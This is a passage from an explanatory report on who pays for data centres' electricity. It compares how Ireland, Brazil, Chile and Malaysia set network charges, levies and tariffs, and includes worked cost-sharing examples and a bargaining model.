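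Extra supply seems to have been relatively inexpensive in most American states until 2024, according to Berkeley Lab and Brattle's *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, which attributes most of the growth in costs to transmission and distribution. It names one exception, PJM, which runs the grid for Washington, D.C., and 13 eastern states, including Virginia. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants in advance for being available at peak demand. Crosier and colleagues report that PJM's independent monitor attributed 40% of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centres that would open in 2027 and 2028. Despite high prices, the July 2026 auction drew only about 525 MW of new supply, although the demand forecast had risen by about 2 GW.

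The national figures may be changing as well. In 2025 American electricity prices rose faster than inflation, and the Kleinman Center's *Is a new era of electricity prices beginning* leaves open whether the year was an outlier or the start of faster growth. Ireland probably made the shift earlier. In the Irish Examiner's *Data centre power surge equivalent to adding 160,000 homes to grid*, the energy researcher Paul Deane said that the country had plenty of spare grid and generating capacity when the building began in 2015, and that a decade of data centres had largely used it up. If he is right, part of Fearon's €715 million dates from the years of spare capacity, and the next gigawatt in Dublin will cost other customers more than the last one did, unless new supply is added with it.

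## Who pays for power lines, backup plants and levies

Network charges and levies are policy decisions, unlike wholesale prices, which result from thousands of hourly trades. A regulator decides how much money grid companies may collect each year to pay for lines, substations, maintenance and a return on capital, and then how to divide that sum among customers. The sum hardly depends on how much electricity flows, so when one customer pays less, the others have to cover the difference.

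### Three ways to divide a fixed sum

Regulators mostly divide network costs by some mix of the energy each customer uses, the capacity it has contracted for, and its share of demand at the system's peak.

In a hypothetical district, the network costs €30 million a year. Homes use 40 MW on average and 100 MW at their peak, on a winter evening. A data centre uses 50 MW day and night and has contracted for 60 MW to leave itself some room. The limits on the homes' individual connections add up to 240 MW, well above their peak, because families don't all cook and shower at the same time.

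| Basis of the charge | Homes' share | Homes pay | Data centre pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used | 44% | €13.3 million | €16.7 million |
| Share of system peak | 67% | €20 million | €10 million |
| Contracted capacity | 80% | €24 million | €6 million |

Charging by energy used is simple and rewards people who use less, but engineers size lines for peak demand, so a steady user pays for more network than it needs. Charging by peak demand, as Texas does for transmission, follows the cost more closely, and a steady data centre there pays about half as much per unit of electricity as a household. A customer with its own generators can pay even less by running them during the few hours that set the charge. A capacity charge makes a company pay for grid capacity it reserves but doesn't use, though it is hard on people who live alone and use little electricity.

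None of these rules depends on who caused the cost. Suppose the homes were there first and paid the whole €30 million. If the network has room for the data centre, its arrival lowers their bills under every rule. If the utility has to build lines costing another €15 million a year, the homes pay €20 million by energy, €30 million by peak or €36 million by capacity, so they gain, break even or lose. If the new lines cost €24 million a year because the easy routes are taken, the homes pay €36 million even under the peak rule, which is €6 million more than before, although the utility built the lines for the data centre. A regulator can avoid this by billing the data centre for the extra lines, but on a meshed grid it is often hard to identify them, since a reinforcement for one customer also serves others.

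### What the Irish percentages measure

RTÉ's *Government warned of rising household bills as data centres strain grid* (2025) reported that domestic bills would rise by 8% to 21% over five years, while those of large energy users, including data centres, would fall by 14%. The household figures come from the *Price Review Six Impact Analysis Note* (2025) by the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), Ireland's energy regulator, which sets the grid companies' revenues every five years. The note accompanied the CRU's draft decision for 2026 to 2030.

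The percentages are changes in network charges, not whole bills. They compare 2024/25 with 2029/30 for a few example customers, before inflation. Grid companies bill these charges to electricity suppliers, which may not pass them on in full. The lower figure assumes only the spending CRU had already approved, and the higher one assumes the companies also use all the extra funding available to them.

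| Example customer | Yearly use | Network charges 2024/25 | Network charges 2029/30 | Cents per kWh, 2024/25 | Cents per kWh, 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban household | 3,682 kWh | €374 | €404 to €454 | 10.2 | 11.0 to 12.3 |
| Hotel | 1.25 GWh | €91,887 | €94,207 to €106,793 | 7.4 | 7.5 to 8.5 |
| University | 12.5 GWh | €643,515 | €616,724 to €708,104 | 5.1 | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Extra-large user | 190 GWh | €6.48 million | €5.29 million to €6.26 million | 3.4 | 2.8 to 3.3 |

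Network charges make up about 30% of an average household bill, according to CRU. If €374 in network charges is 30% of a bill, the whole bill is about €1,250, and a rise of €29 to €80 adds about 2% to 6%.

The extra-large customer uses as much electricity as a 22 MW data centre running constantly, and its charges fall by 3% to 18% before adjusting for inflation. RTÉ's 14% is within that range, but it probably isn't comparable with the household figures, because it seems to be adjusted for inflation and they are not. CRU also gives the household change after inflation, which ranges from a fall of 4% to a rise of 8%, so it must have expected prices in general to rise by about 12%. The same adjustment turns the extra-large customer's 3% to 18% fall into a fall of 14% to 27%, and the smaller of those figures matches RTÉ's.

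Large users' charges fall mainly because most of the money goes to transmission, which CRU expects to become cheaper as the costs of an emergency programme that included backup generators come to an end. An extra-large user takes power at high voltage, and only about an eighth of its charges go to distribution lines. Households put about two-thirds of their network charges towards distribution, and CRU expects that part to rise by 22% to 35%.

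The comparison also depends on the starting year. Between 2020/21 and 2024/25, the extra-large user's network charges rose by 167%, against 35% for households, and CRU describes most of the coming fall in the extra-large user's charges as a reversal of that rise. If charges in 2020/21 are set at 100, the extra-large user's charges rise to 267 and then fall to between 218 and 258, while the household's rise to 135 and then to between 146 and 164. Over the nine years, the extra-large user's charges still rise by more.

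Critics still see a subsidy. In *Households forced to pay more to subsidise energy bills for big companies*, Lynn Boylan, a Sinn Féin member of the European Parliament, points out that CRU names a dozen "cost drivers" and that data centres are not among them. CRU sorts spending by purpose, such as decarbonisation or resilience, rather than by which customers made it necessary, so its figures can't show how much data centres add. They do show that extra-large users and households paid almost the same for transmission in 2024/25, about 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Extra-large users pay less per kilowatt-hour overall because they aren't charged for local lines they don't use.

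Equal payment per unit is fair if both customers cause similar costs. That is doubtful for new transmission lines, because data centres and technology companies account for 89% of the demand growth that EirGrid projects over the next decade, according to RTÉ. But much of the distribution spending has little to do with them. It prepares the local network for up to a million electric cars and 680,000 heat pumps, and CRU's *Price Review Six* (2025) sets aside €0.89 billion to protect lines against storms. In the higher case, decarbonisation adds €46, resilience €41 and the offshore grid €21, and savings elsewhere bring the total rise down to €80.

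CRU's estimates also assume that demand grows. Data centres pay part of the fixed sum if they arrive as forecast, but if they arrive late, the grid companies collect less than CRU allowed them and recover the shortfall from all customers later. CRU made a €150.57 million correction of this kind in the allowed revenues for 2025, partly because transmission charges had brought in too little and partly because the demand forecast had changed.

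The final decision, in December 2025, was somewhat worse for households than the draft. William Fry's *CRU Approves "Historic" Investment Allowance of up to €18.9 Billion* reports that the CRU approved €13.8 billion of spending, with up to €18.9 billion available, and expected a typical household's network charges to rise by an average of €12 to €21 a year. The draft estimate was €6 to €16. Boylan, citing the final impact analysis, gives a total rise of 15% to 28% for households and a fall of 6% to 20% for the largest users.

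Charges have so far risen faster than that average of €12 a year. They rose by about €29 in October 2025 (CRU, 2025) and by about €41 in October 2026 (CRU). Together, these rises add about €70, more than the €60 that five years at €12 would add, though later rises may be smaller.

In October 2026 CRU also cut the levy that supports renewable generators by two-thirds, which saves a household about €12 a year. Households now pay a flat €0.51 a month, while medium and large businesses pay €0.24 a month for each kilovolt-ampere (roughly a kilowatt) of capacity. A data centre that constantly used all of its 50 MW of contracted capacity would pay about €144,000 a year, or 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the example household pays about 0.17 cents. The sums are small this year, but a capacity charge favours a steady load, and this would matter much more in a year when the levy was high.

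The CRU is reviewing how it structures network charges. Farrell and Curtis (2025), in their *Opening Statement* to a parliamentary committee on behalf of ESRI, said that Irish tariffs do not reflect costs. They want unit prices to cover generation and standing charges to cover each customer's fair share of fixed costs. That would be more efficient, but households that use little electricity would pay more if it moved costs from unit prices to standing charges.

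### A subsidy from households to large users, 2009 to 2022

Until recently, Ireland openly subsidised large electricity users. In 2009, because large employers were threatening to leave during the financial crisis, the state moved €50 million a year in network charges from large users to other customers. The beneficiaries included manufacturers, heavy industry and data centres, as CRU's chairperson explained in The Irish Times' *Domestic customers to get refunds for being overcharged on ESB bills* (2023).

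The grid companies also applied the measure wrongly. Between 2011/12 and 2021/22, households paid €100.86 million more than the policy required, and large users paid that much less, according to CRU. Households got the money back in 2023/24 as a reduction of about €54 each, and large users are repaying it over three years. The refund corrected only this error and left in place the intended transfer of €550 million over the same eleven years, which was lawful policy.

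The CRU ended the arrangement from October 2022, the energy minister told parliament in a written answer (Oireachtas, 2023). The CRU expected the change to save the average household about €40 a year, or 12% of its network charges, according to Energy Ireland's *CRU aims to incentivise demand reduction in challenging times* (2023).

### The emergency generators

In September 2021 CRU published a plan for a possible shortage of generating capacity over the following winters, which included buying temporary power plants. EirGrid now has four, at North Wall and Huntstown in Dublin, Shannonbridge in the midlands and Tarbert on the west coast. EirGrid's *Temporary Emergency Generation* (2025) puts their combined capacity at about 650 MW, though The Irish Times' *Surge in demand for power forces EirGrid to switch on emergency power* (2026) gives 505 MW. They run on gas or distillate, a form of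 diesel, and can start within 15 minutes. They don't sell power in the ordinary market, and anything they earn above their costs when they run goes back to the customers who pay network charges.

The four have cost about €1 billion to date. The contract for the North Wall plant alone is worth €508.7 million over five years, or €357 million if the state needs the plant for only three, according to The Irish Times' *Government plan for emergency power to avoid blackouts will cost €500m* (2022).

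Taxpayers and electricity customers have shared the cost. For the second batch of plants, the state provided €350 million at the start, and EirGrid recovers the running costs through transmission charges. According to the minister in Oireachtas (2022), CRU estimated that this batch would cost the average household about €40 in the following year, not counting anything the state might recover by selling the machines.

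CRU tried to make the largest users pay more. In August 2022 it had €478 million of security-of-supply costs to recover through the next year's network charges, and it proposed to raise €100 million of this through four new tariffs. The law firm Arthur Cox describes them in its briefing *New use of system tariffs for large energy users and others* (2022). Everyone would pay the first, a higher rate between five and seven in the evening. Only extra-large users would pay the other three, which applied to rapid growth in their demand, power used when there was little wind, and power used during an official alert about supply. The alert tariff would have been up to €215.40 per megawatt-hour. The low-wind tariff was only €7.77 per megawatt-hour, but in 2021 wind was low enough to trigger it about a third of the time, so a data centre drawing a constant 100 MW would have paid about €2.3 million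 a year.

The law firm Arthur Cox and the economists at ESRI both objected to recovering the cost of generators through transmission tariffs, which are meant to pay for power lines. Arthur Cox doubted that CRU had the power to do this and thought the law pointed to the public-service levy instead. ESRI told CRU that the approach was not cost-reflective. Their objection is reasonable, but it concerns the form of the charge, not the principle that customers who add most to a shortage should pay most to cover it.

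A month later CRU kept only the evening tariff and softened it. Large users now pay 10% more from 5 to 7 p.m. than at other times, and CRU lowered the off-peak rate so that customers with a flat load, such as data centres, would not lose out. The rest of the €478 million went into ordinary charges, and CRU expected its changes that autumn to add about €41 a year to household bills, according to The Irish Times' *Large users will pay 10% more for peak-time electricity use* (2022).

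Data centres also bore some of the cost because they pay transmission charges on every unit of electricity, which is partly why large users' charges rose so fast up to 2024/25. If customers shared the cost strictly by energy use, data centres would bear 23% of it and homes 28%, based on 2025 consumption. Whether 23% is enough depends on what caused the shortage. In a memo obtained by RTÉ, senior officials blamed soaring demand "largely attributable to data centres", and Irish data centres' average load did grow by about 460 MW between 2015 and 2022, equal to roughly 70% of the emergency capacity. But Arthur Cox points to companies that won contracts to build new plants and failed to deliver them, and to the closure of older plants. Ireland would probably have needed far fewer emergency generators without the data centres, and it might have needed none if the contracted plants had arrived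 on time.

EirGrid first used the backup generators in a shortage on 24 June 2026, when it ran North Wall. In August it ran Tarbert for just over an hour during a solar eclipse, when there was little wind and three large power stations were shut for maintenance. Those two short runs produced little electricity for €1 billion, but the plants also serve as insurance. By March 2025, EirGrid had already issued five warnings of tight supply in which the standby capacity kept the system out of a formal alert.

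AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland's Data Center Crisis Means for the EU's AI Sovereignty Plans* probably overstates the cost to households when it attributes an average of roughly €100 per family on 2024 bills to emergency generators and grid upgrades. That is almost exactly the rise in network charges that CRU announced for 2024/25, which was €8.42 a month, or about €101 a year. About €54 of the annual rise came from the end of the one-year refund for the 2009 subsidy. The remaining €47 or so also covers the revenue correction for past years and €131 million of liabilities for generator outages.

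### Brazil's levies and the customers who avoid them

Levies are a larger part of the bill in Brazil. The regulator, Aneel, sets the price that captive customers pay, while free-market customers pay the local distributor only for the use of its lines. Since January 2024, any business on medium or high voltage has been able to choose the free market, so a data centre of any size can buy there. Homes and small shops are still captive.

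Both groups pay levies, mostly through their network charges. The largest levy goes into the Energy Development Account (CDE in Portuguese), which pays for discounts to poor households, diesel for Amazon towns off the national grid, and reduced network charges for buyers of wind and solar power, among other things. Its 2025 budget was about R$49 billion, or about R$75 per megawatt-hour if spread evenly over the roughly 650 TWh Brazil consumes in a year. The actual rate varies by region and voltage.

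Companies don't pay this levy on electricity they generate and consume themselves. The exemption made sense for a steelworks with its own dam, which took little from the public system. But Law 11,488 of 2007 extended it to customers with at least 3 MW of demand who own part of a company set up to generate power, even when the plant is a thousand kilometres away and the electricity arrives over the public grid. Wind and solar developers began selling power through deals that qualified the customer for the exemption. The customer took a stake in the generating company, in some deals with voting rights but little of the economic interest, and signed a long contract for the output.

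At the average rate, a 100 MW data centre that runs constantly and counts as a self-producer would avoid paying about R$66 million a year. That is little more than a thousandth of the fund, so other customers would hardly notice. They would pay much more if many large users did the same. If a fifth of the country's consumption were exempt and the fund stayed the same size, everyone else's rate would rise by a quarter. Data centres used less than 2% of Brazil's electricity in 2024, so heavy industry must account for most of the avoidance so far.

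Brazil changed the rules with two laws in 2025. Law 15,235, in October, exempted registered low-income families from energy charges on their first 80 kilowatt-hours a month, with the CDE fund covering the cost. Law 15,269, in November, raised the threshold for new self-producers who qualify through a shareholding to 30 MW of total contracted demand, at sites of at least 3 MW each. It also tied the benefit more closely to the customer's real share in the generating company. Existing arrangements keep their previous treatment. The law caps the CDE fund from 2027, with exceptions, and opens the free market to small businesses within two years and to households within three.

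The new threshold shuts out a supermarket chain or a factory that needs 10 MW, but a large AI data centre clears it easily. The reform therefore makes the exemption harder for mid-sized companies to get and leaves it open to the largest new electricity users, provided they buy a genuine stake in a power plant.

### Chile's frozen prices

Chilean households have seen the sharpest recent electricity price rises of the four countries, and the cause goes back to 2019. That October, protests over a metro fare in Santiago grew into a national crisis, and the government cancelled an electricity price rise averaging 9.2%. A law passed in November held captive customers' prices at their level in the first half of the year. Generators still had contracts at higher prices, so the law delayed payment of the difference, up to US$1.35 billion.

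The plan was to repay them without a large price rise. Cheaper contracts, many of them for wind and solar power, were due to start in the following years, and once supply cost less than the frozen price, the difference would pay off the debt. But the contracts were in dollars, the peso lost value, and fuel prices rose. The debt reached its limit around the beginning of 2022, well ahead of schedule. A second law that August allowed more borrowing and kept prices down for the smallest users, and by 2024 the total was about US$6 billion. That is more than US$800 for each of some seven million captive customers, before interest.

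A third law, in April 2024, ended the freeze and spread repayment out to 2035. Bills rose in July and October 2024 and again in January 2025, with a projected combined rise of up to 60% for some customers. Households were paying the current cost of electricity plus part of the past cost. In October 2025 the authorities admitted that a calculation error had inflated the charges, and the energy minister lost his job.

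Data centres did not cause the debt. Those in the Santiago region had a capacity of roughly 90 MW in 2021, an estimate based on industry figures for 2026 and the growth since 2021. Even at full load, they would have used about 1% of the country's electricity, and the debt was already close to its limit by then. Large data centres also buy in the free market, whereas the debt arose from contracts that distributors had signed for captive customers. The dollar exchange rate, fuel prices and the decision to postpone the bill are enough to explain the debt.

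The building boom coincided with the start of household repayments, so it is easy to blame for the rise in bills. It can still affect those bills through transmission. Chile recovers most of the cost of its national lines through a charge on each unit of electricity, which both free-market and captive customers pay. A data centre therefore pays a lot for its size, as it does under the energy rule in the €30 million district. If it uses lines that Chile has to build anyway to bring southern wind power to Santiago, it lowers the charge for everyone else. If it needs further lines that cost more than it pays, households cover part of the difference while still repaying costs from 2019.

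## Special tariffs, supply contracts and capacity that goes unused

Ireland, Brazil and Chile charge data centres under their general rules for large users. Malaysia now has a tariff class for data centres and a penalty for companies that ask for more power than they use. Malaysia is also a good place to trace who pays, because one utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), dominates supply on the peninsula and the government approves its prices.

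### The Malaysian tariff of July 2025

Until July 2025, TNB classified its customers as domestic, commercial, industrial, mining or agricultural. Energy made up 91% of the old tariff structure and fixed infrastructure 9%, the deputy prime minister said in The Vibes' *Nation unveils new electricity tariff structure to support energy transition goals*. This matched costs poorly, because lines and power stations cost much the same whether or not people use them.

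The new tariff sorts customers by the voltage of their supply. Homes and small shops use low voltage, factories mostly use medium voltage, and the largest sites connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines. Each bill has an energy charge for producing the electricity, a capacity charge for keeping enough plant available, a network charge for the lines, and a retail charge for metering and billing.

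The government also raised the base rate, the average price before monthly adjustments for fuel. In December 2024 it approved an increase of 14.2%, from 39.95 to 45.62 sen per kilowatt-hour (a sen is a hundredth of a ringgit, RM), and the Energy Commission later trimmed the new rate to 45.40 sen (SoyaCincau, 2025). The larger of the rate's two parts, which must be generation given its size, rose from 26.20 to 32.42 sen, according to Mohanlall, Selveraj and colleagues (2025) in *ASEAN's Road to Net Zero 2050*, an issue of the Commission's magazine. The smaller part fell from 13.75 to 12.98 sen.

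The Commission nevertheless announced an average cut of 19%, measured against the old base rate plus a fuel surcharge. With a surcharge of 16 sen, a customer had paid 55.95 sen, and the new rate of 45.40 sen is 19% lower. The reform moved much of the fuel cost from the surcharge into the base rate, so a customer who had been exempt from the surcharge would have seen a rise without some other relief.

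Data centres in Malaysia moved into a new ultra-high-voltage tariff class, and analysts expected them to pay an average of about 60 sen per kilowatt-hour, with bills 10% to 15% higher than before. Public Investment Bank put the extra cost for a 100 MW site at up to RM63 million a year (Tang, 2025, *Data centres in Malaysia to pay 10%–15% more for electricity, analysts say*). For a site that always runs at full load, that is 7.2 sen per kilowatt-hour, which implies an old price of about 53 sen and a rise of 14%, consistent with the analysts' range.

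The new charges are hardest on large users whose demand is uneven. Suppose a company pays a hypothetical RM50 a month for each kilowatt of its maximum demand. If it runs constantly at that maximum, it uses 730 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt each month, so the charge works out at 6.8 sen per kilowatt-hour. If it averages half its maximum, the charge is 13.7 sen. Data centres run closer to their maximum than most customers, but not at a constant level. According to Eco-Business' *Malaysia’s electricity tariff reforms will help companies measure true cost*, the Commission has learnt that their consumption rises at lunchtime and at night, when people shop online or watch TikTok.

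A Malaysian household that uses less than 1,500 kilowatt-hours a month pays 44.43 sen per kilowatt-hour before any discount, made up of 27.03 for energy, 4.55 for capacity and 12.85 for the network. A data centre at 60 sen pays about a third more. In Ireland, the largest users pay lower network charges per unit because they need no local lines, so costs alone would not explain the Malaysian gap. The higher price makes sense if new plants for data centres cost more than old ones, or if the government wants data centres to contribute more. The government says the tariff class will give the sector a stable and sustainable supply (The Vibes, *Ministry rules out domestic water tariff increase to support data centre expansion*).

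### What shields households, and where the shield ends

Most of the protection depends on how much electricity a home uses. Homes that use up to 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month get an efficiency discount. Those that use up to 600 also do not pay the RM10 retail charge or the monthly fuel adjustment.

That adjustment replaced a review every six months. About half of Malaysia's generation depends on imported coal and gas, and TNB now passes cost changes on to customers each month as a surcharge or rebate. According to *High fuel prices finally hit EVs* (2026), the surcharge for May 2026 was 1.38 sen per kilowatt-hour after an electricity industry fund contributed RM91 million to keep it down.

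The adjustment covers fuel prices, contracts with power plants and other generation costs, according to the Energy Commission. This makes it the most likely way for a data centre to raise Malaysian household bills. When new demand brings more expensive plants into use, homes that use more than 600 kilowatt-hours pay part of the extra cost within months. Smaller users pay none of it at least until the government resets the base rate, which it has fixed until December 2027. The government may then choose to protect them again, at the expense of taxpayers or other customers.

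The thresholds matter most in hot weather. At the May rate, a home that normally uses 600 kilowatt-hours and uses 700 in a heatwave pays RM44 for the extra electricity. It also pays RM10 for the retail charge and nearly RM10 for the fuel adjustment on all 700 units. Its bill rises by about RM64 although no tariff has changed, and the family could easily blame the data centres.

### Charging by profit, and a market of their own

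On 1 December 2026 the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told TNB staff that data centres should pay even more. The government will study a multi-tier tariff for electricity and water that would charge data centres, multinationals and very profitable companies higher rates without raising them for homes, as reported in Malaysiakini's *Govt mulls multi-tier electricity rate for data centres* (2026). "Their profit margins are substantial," Anwar said of data centre investors. The review is meant to keep power affordable for households, according to The Star's *Govt reviewing multi-tier electricity tariff structure, says Anwar* (2026).

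A rate that depends on profit would undo part of the 2025 reform, which stopped classifying customers by economic activity so that prices would reflect the cost of supply. Two factories with the same load cost the same to supply, whatever their profits, so charging the more profitable one more is a tax collected through the electricity bill. A government may have good reasons for such a tax, but profit is an awkward basis when a foreign group owns the data centre and decides what its subsidiary earns. A charge for the new plants and lines that a company makes necessary would be easier to defend and harder to avoid.

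The separate wholesale market that Zulkifli described, due by 2029 or 2030, could work in that way. If data centres and other very large users bought their power there, their demand would raise the price in that market and not the cost of supplying homes. This would hold only if the plants selling there were additional to existing ones. If owners of cheap existing plants could sell wherever they earned most, homes would be left with the expensive plants, and the large users' demand would still indirectly raise the cost of supplying homes.

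One objection to charging data centres more is that the investment will go to a cheaper neighbour. Data centres in many South-East Asian countries pay on average 7% less than a typical industrial user, according to a Wood Mackenzie analysis that Crampes and Estache cite. At a price of 60 sen per kWh, a 7% discount saves a site drawing a constant 100 MW about RM37 million a year. Governments also compete through tax incentives.

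So far the higher tariff has not stopped the growth. Data centres drew 1.05 GW in the first quarter of 2026, 117% more than a year earlier and 24% more than in the previous quarter, and sixteen applications for very large sites were under review, according to The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026). The rise in demand is limited evidence of how companies respond to the tariff, because they had committed to most of the sites behind it before they knew the new price. The applications are better evidence, but a company can apply and never build.

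### Declared demand and the load that arrives

Companies that never build, or that build and use little power, create a risk of stranded assets, which are plants and lines built for demand that does not arrive or does not last, and that someone must still pay for. The utility plans for each site's declared demand, the maximum power that its owner says it will need. Malaysia's deputy trade minister, Liew Chin Tong, told parliament that the country's data centres were drawing 603 MW in June 2025, or 47% of the 1,276 MW declared. *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity* (Choy, 2025) reports that Liew also said the Energy Commission had found signs of speculative applications.

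| Malaysian data centres | Date | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Load drawn | June 2025 | 0.6 GW |
| Declared maximum demand | June 2025 | 1.3 GW |
| Load drawn | First quarter of 2026 | 1.05 GW |
| Planned supply to 36 operating sites | First quarter of 2026 | 4.5 GW |
| Planned supply to 23 sites under construction | Mid-2026 | 3.8 GW |
| Approved supply | August 2026 | 12.3 GW |
| Projected peak demand of the sector | 2030 | 8.39 GW |

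The planned supply figures come from the energy ministry, as reported by Bernama (2026), and the last two rows come from The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). The load in early 2026 was only 23% of the 4.5 GW that the operating sites may draw once they are full. The 1,276 MW figure probably covers a narrower group of sites, or the demand they had declared for that year.

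Operators may leave reserved capacity unused for honest reasons, since they fill a building in phases as customers sign up and servers arrive. But a company that can reserve power cheaply has an incentive to reserve more than it needs, because substations near the hubs are scarce and a site with a secured supply is easier to lease or sell.

Liew said that the Commission had lowered its projections to reduce the risk that other consumers would pay for unused capacity. The 8.39 GW forecast for 2030 is about two-thirds of what the country has approved, but still eight times the load of early 2026. Forecasts have also been too low. Mohanlall and colleagues reported that in 2024 the rating agency Moody's expected data centres to need about 500 MW within two years, and they needed twice that.

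### What a company pays for power it does not use

TNB's *Connection Charge Book* (2025) requires a new customer on medium or high voltage to declare the maximum demand it expects in each of its first four years, and a final maximum for the finished site. In each of those four years, its highest monthly demand must reach 85% of that year's declared figure. In the fifth and sixth years, it must reach 75% of the final figure. If the customer has ever drawn more than the required level, the higher reading becomes the new requirement. The customer pays RM8.50 a month for every kilowatt it falls short. TNB says the rules are meant to stop customers from declaring too much, which wastes generating capacity at everyone's expense.

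The 85% requirement applies to peak demand, although press reports often describe it as a duty to use 85% of the electricity. A site that reaches its target once in a month avoids the charge, even if it runs at half that level for the rest of the month.

The charge was also small. Suppose a company declares 80 MW for its third year and draws a steady 40 MW. Its target is 68 MW, so it is 28 MW short and pays RM238,000 a month, or RM2.9 million a year. Its electricity costs RM210 million a year at 60 sen per kWh. A penalty of 1.4% of the bill would hardly deter anyone from reserving power in a place where substations are filling up.

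In December 2026 the digital ministry announced a charge of RM89.64 per kilowatt for new data centre projects, up from RM8.50. Free Malaysia Today's *New data centre projects subject to higher load connection charge* (2026) does not say under what conditions a company has to pay it. The old rate equals TNB's penalty for unused demand, so the new charge is almost certainly the same penalty at about ten and a half times the rate. If so, the company in the example would pay RM30 million a year, or 14% of its bill, and would have a good reason to declare 50 MW instead of 80 MW.

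Since 2025 Malaysia has also tried to screen out speculative projects before they connect. A new data centre needs customer contracts, proof of finance and approval from a task force led by the trade and digital ministers, according to w.media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers* (2026).

### A plant built for load that half arrives

This example uses invented, round numbers. Several data centres declare 1,000 MW between them, and the utility signs a 20-year contract with a new power plant to serve them. The plant's fixed cost is RM600 million a year, or RM50 a month for each kilowatt, which comes to RM12 billion over the contract. Fuel is left out because the plant burns it only when it runs. The data centres pay RM50 a month for each kilowatt they actually draw, but they draw only 500 MW.

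| Case | Data centres pay over 20 years | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 MW arrives | RM12.0 billion | nothing |
| Half arrives, no minimum payment | RM6.0 billion | RM6.0 billion |
| Half arrives, data centres pay for at least 800 MW for 20 years | RM9.6 billion | RM2.4 billion |
| Half arrives, data centres pay for at least 800 MW for 10 years | RM7.8 billion | RM4.2 billion |
| Half arrives, RM8.50 penalty on unused demand for six years | RM6.2 billion | RM5.8 billion |
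| Half arrives, RM89.64 penalty on unused demand for six years | RM8.0 billion | RM4.0 billion |

The last two rows apply TNB's thresholds to a customer that declares the full 1,000 MW from the start. They assume that the December increase leaves the thresholds and the six-year period unchanged, and that the utility uses the penalties to lower other customers' bills.

At RM89.64, the penalty more than covers the cost of the idle half of the plant during the first four years. But it recovers only a third of the total, because it ends after six years, when fourteen years of plant costs remain. A minimum-payment contract, under which the customer pays for an agreed share of its declared demand whether it uses it or not, recovers more if it lasts as long as the plant. If it lasts half as long, the other customers pay most of what they would have paid without one.

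Malaysia's rules for power lines are stricter than this, but they end even sooner. A high-voltage customer must pay upfront any part of the connection cost that 15 years of electricity sales will not cover. For its first five years, it must also pay at least 2% of the net capital cost each month. If it leaves during those five years, it pays 1/120 of the project's net cost for each remaining month. A company that leaves after two years therefore pays 30% of the net cost, and the exit charge ends after five years.

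Malaysia's regulator, the Energy Commission, says that short commitments by some operators could make it harder to recover the cost of new plants and lines, according to Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia’s power system*. Eco-Business' *‘Stranded’ solar a growing risk as capital costs rise* reports the same difficulty for solar farm developers, because bankers and data centre operators want contracts of different lengths. Crampes and Estache add that private equity funds, which will supply much of the money for data centres, often plan to sell within five to seven years. By then, TNB's penalties will have ended or be about to end.

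The cost to a household depends on how much capacity goes unused. If other customers buy 100 TWh a year, the RM6 billion in the second row adds 0.3 sen to each kilowatt-hour, or 90 sen a month for a home that uses 300 kilowatt-hours. If Malaysia built plants at the same cost for all 12.3 GW it has approved, and the data centres peaked at 8.39 GW, the idle 3.9 GW would add about 2.3 sen per kilowatt-hour, which is 5% of the base rate and RM7 a month for the same home.

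Growth in other customers' demand would absorb some of the excess capacity. The energy ministry expects peak demand to rise from 21.3 GW in 2026 to 33.5 GW in 2035, when it expects data centres to use 73,274 GWh, an average of 8.4 GW. This leaves roughly 5 GW of growth from other customers, or about half a gigawatt a year. They would therefore need the idle half of the plant in the example within about a year, so all the losses in the table are too high for Malaysia as it stands. They would take seven years to absorb an excess of 3.9 GW. The same does not apply to a substation and lines built for one campus in Johor, because nobody can move them to where the new demand is.

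### Bargaining over the price

Large data centres often negotiate their price with the utility instead of accepting a published tariff. Crampes and Estache cite a review of 50 American regulatory cases by Martin and Peskoe, who found that current rates and contracts let data centres shift some of their energy costs to other customers. To see how bargaining power affects the price, Crampes and Estache extend their model of a power system with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard method from game theory. Each party gets at least what it would have if the talks failed, and they divide the remaining gain according to their bargaining power.

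In the example from the section on wholesale prices, a unit of electricity costs 80 to supply, including the cost of the plant. Households buy 100 units for 8,000. The data centre would pay nearly 140 for its first unit and 4 less for each one after that.

Suppose first that the regulator fixes the households' price, so the data centre and the utility bargain only with each other. They agree on 15 units, because this gives them the largest joint gain. Those units are worth 1,650 to the data centre and cost 1,200, so there is 450 to share, and the price decides who gets it:

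P = ½ [(1 − σ)v + (1 + σ)k]

Here v is the value of the first unit to the data centre (140), k is the cost of supplying a unit (80), and σ is the data centre's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. If σ is 0, the data centre pays 110 per unit and the utility keeps the whole gain of 450. The price falls to 95 if σ is 0.5 and to 80 if σ is 1. At 80, households lose nothing because the data centre covers its full cost, but the utility gains nothing and has no reason to connect it. Crampes and Estache expect deals at this price where a government wants the investment enough to press the utility to accept, or where the data centre has bribed officials.

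In the second version, the regulator cannot simply protect households and must bargain on their behalf. The quantities stay the same, 100 units for households and 15 for the data centre, and the three parties bargain over both prices. Crampes and Estache leave open what happens if the talks fail, but the result depends on it, as two possibilities show.

| If the talks fail | Households pay, regulator has no bargaining power | Households pay, regulator has all of it |
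|---|---|---|
| The data centre stays out | 8,000 | 7,550 |
| The data centre connects anyway and shares the old 100 units | 9,900 | 9,750 |

If the regulator can keep the data centre out, households at worst keep their existing bill, and a strong regulator can win them the whole gain of 450. If the data centre can connect regardless, failure to reach an agreement leads to a shortage in which the price rises to 100 and the utility earns 2,000 above its costs. The utility will not agree to build unless it earns at least that much, so even with the strongest regulator, households end up 1,750 worse off than before the data centre came.

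Crampes and Estache conclude that households can gain from a data centre if the regulator is strong enough to stop the other two parties from sharing the profit. The example suggests that the regulator must also be able to refuse a connection. Malaysia's task force has that power, although a minister who has promised investment may be reluctant to use it. Crampes and Estache also write that under the strictest regulator households would be paid to use electricity. Their formula gives that result only if the data centre's benefit exceeds the cost of the entire electricity supply, including what households use, which is hard to imagine outside a very small country.

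### Discounts in Asia and a pledge in America

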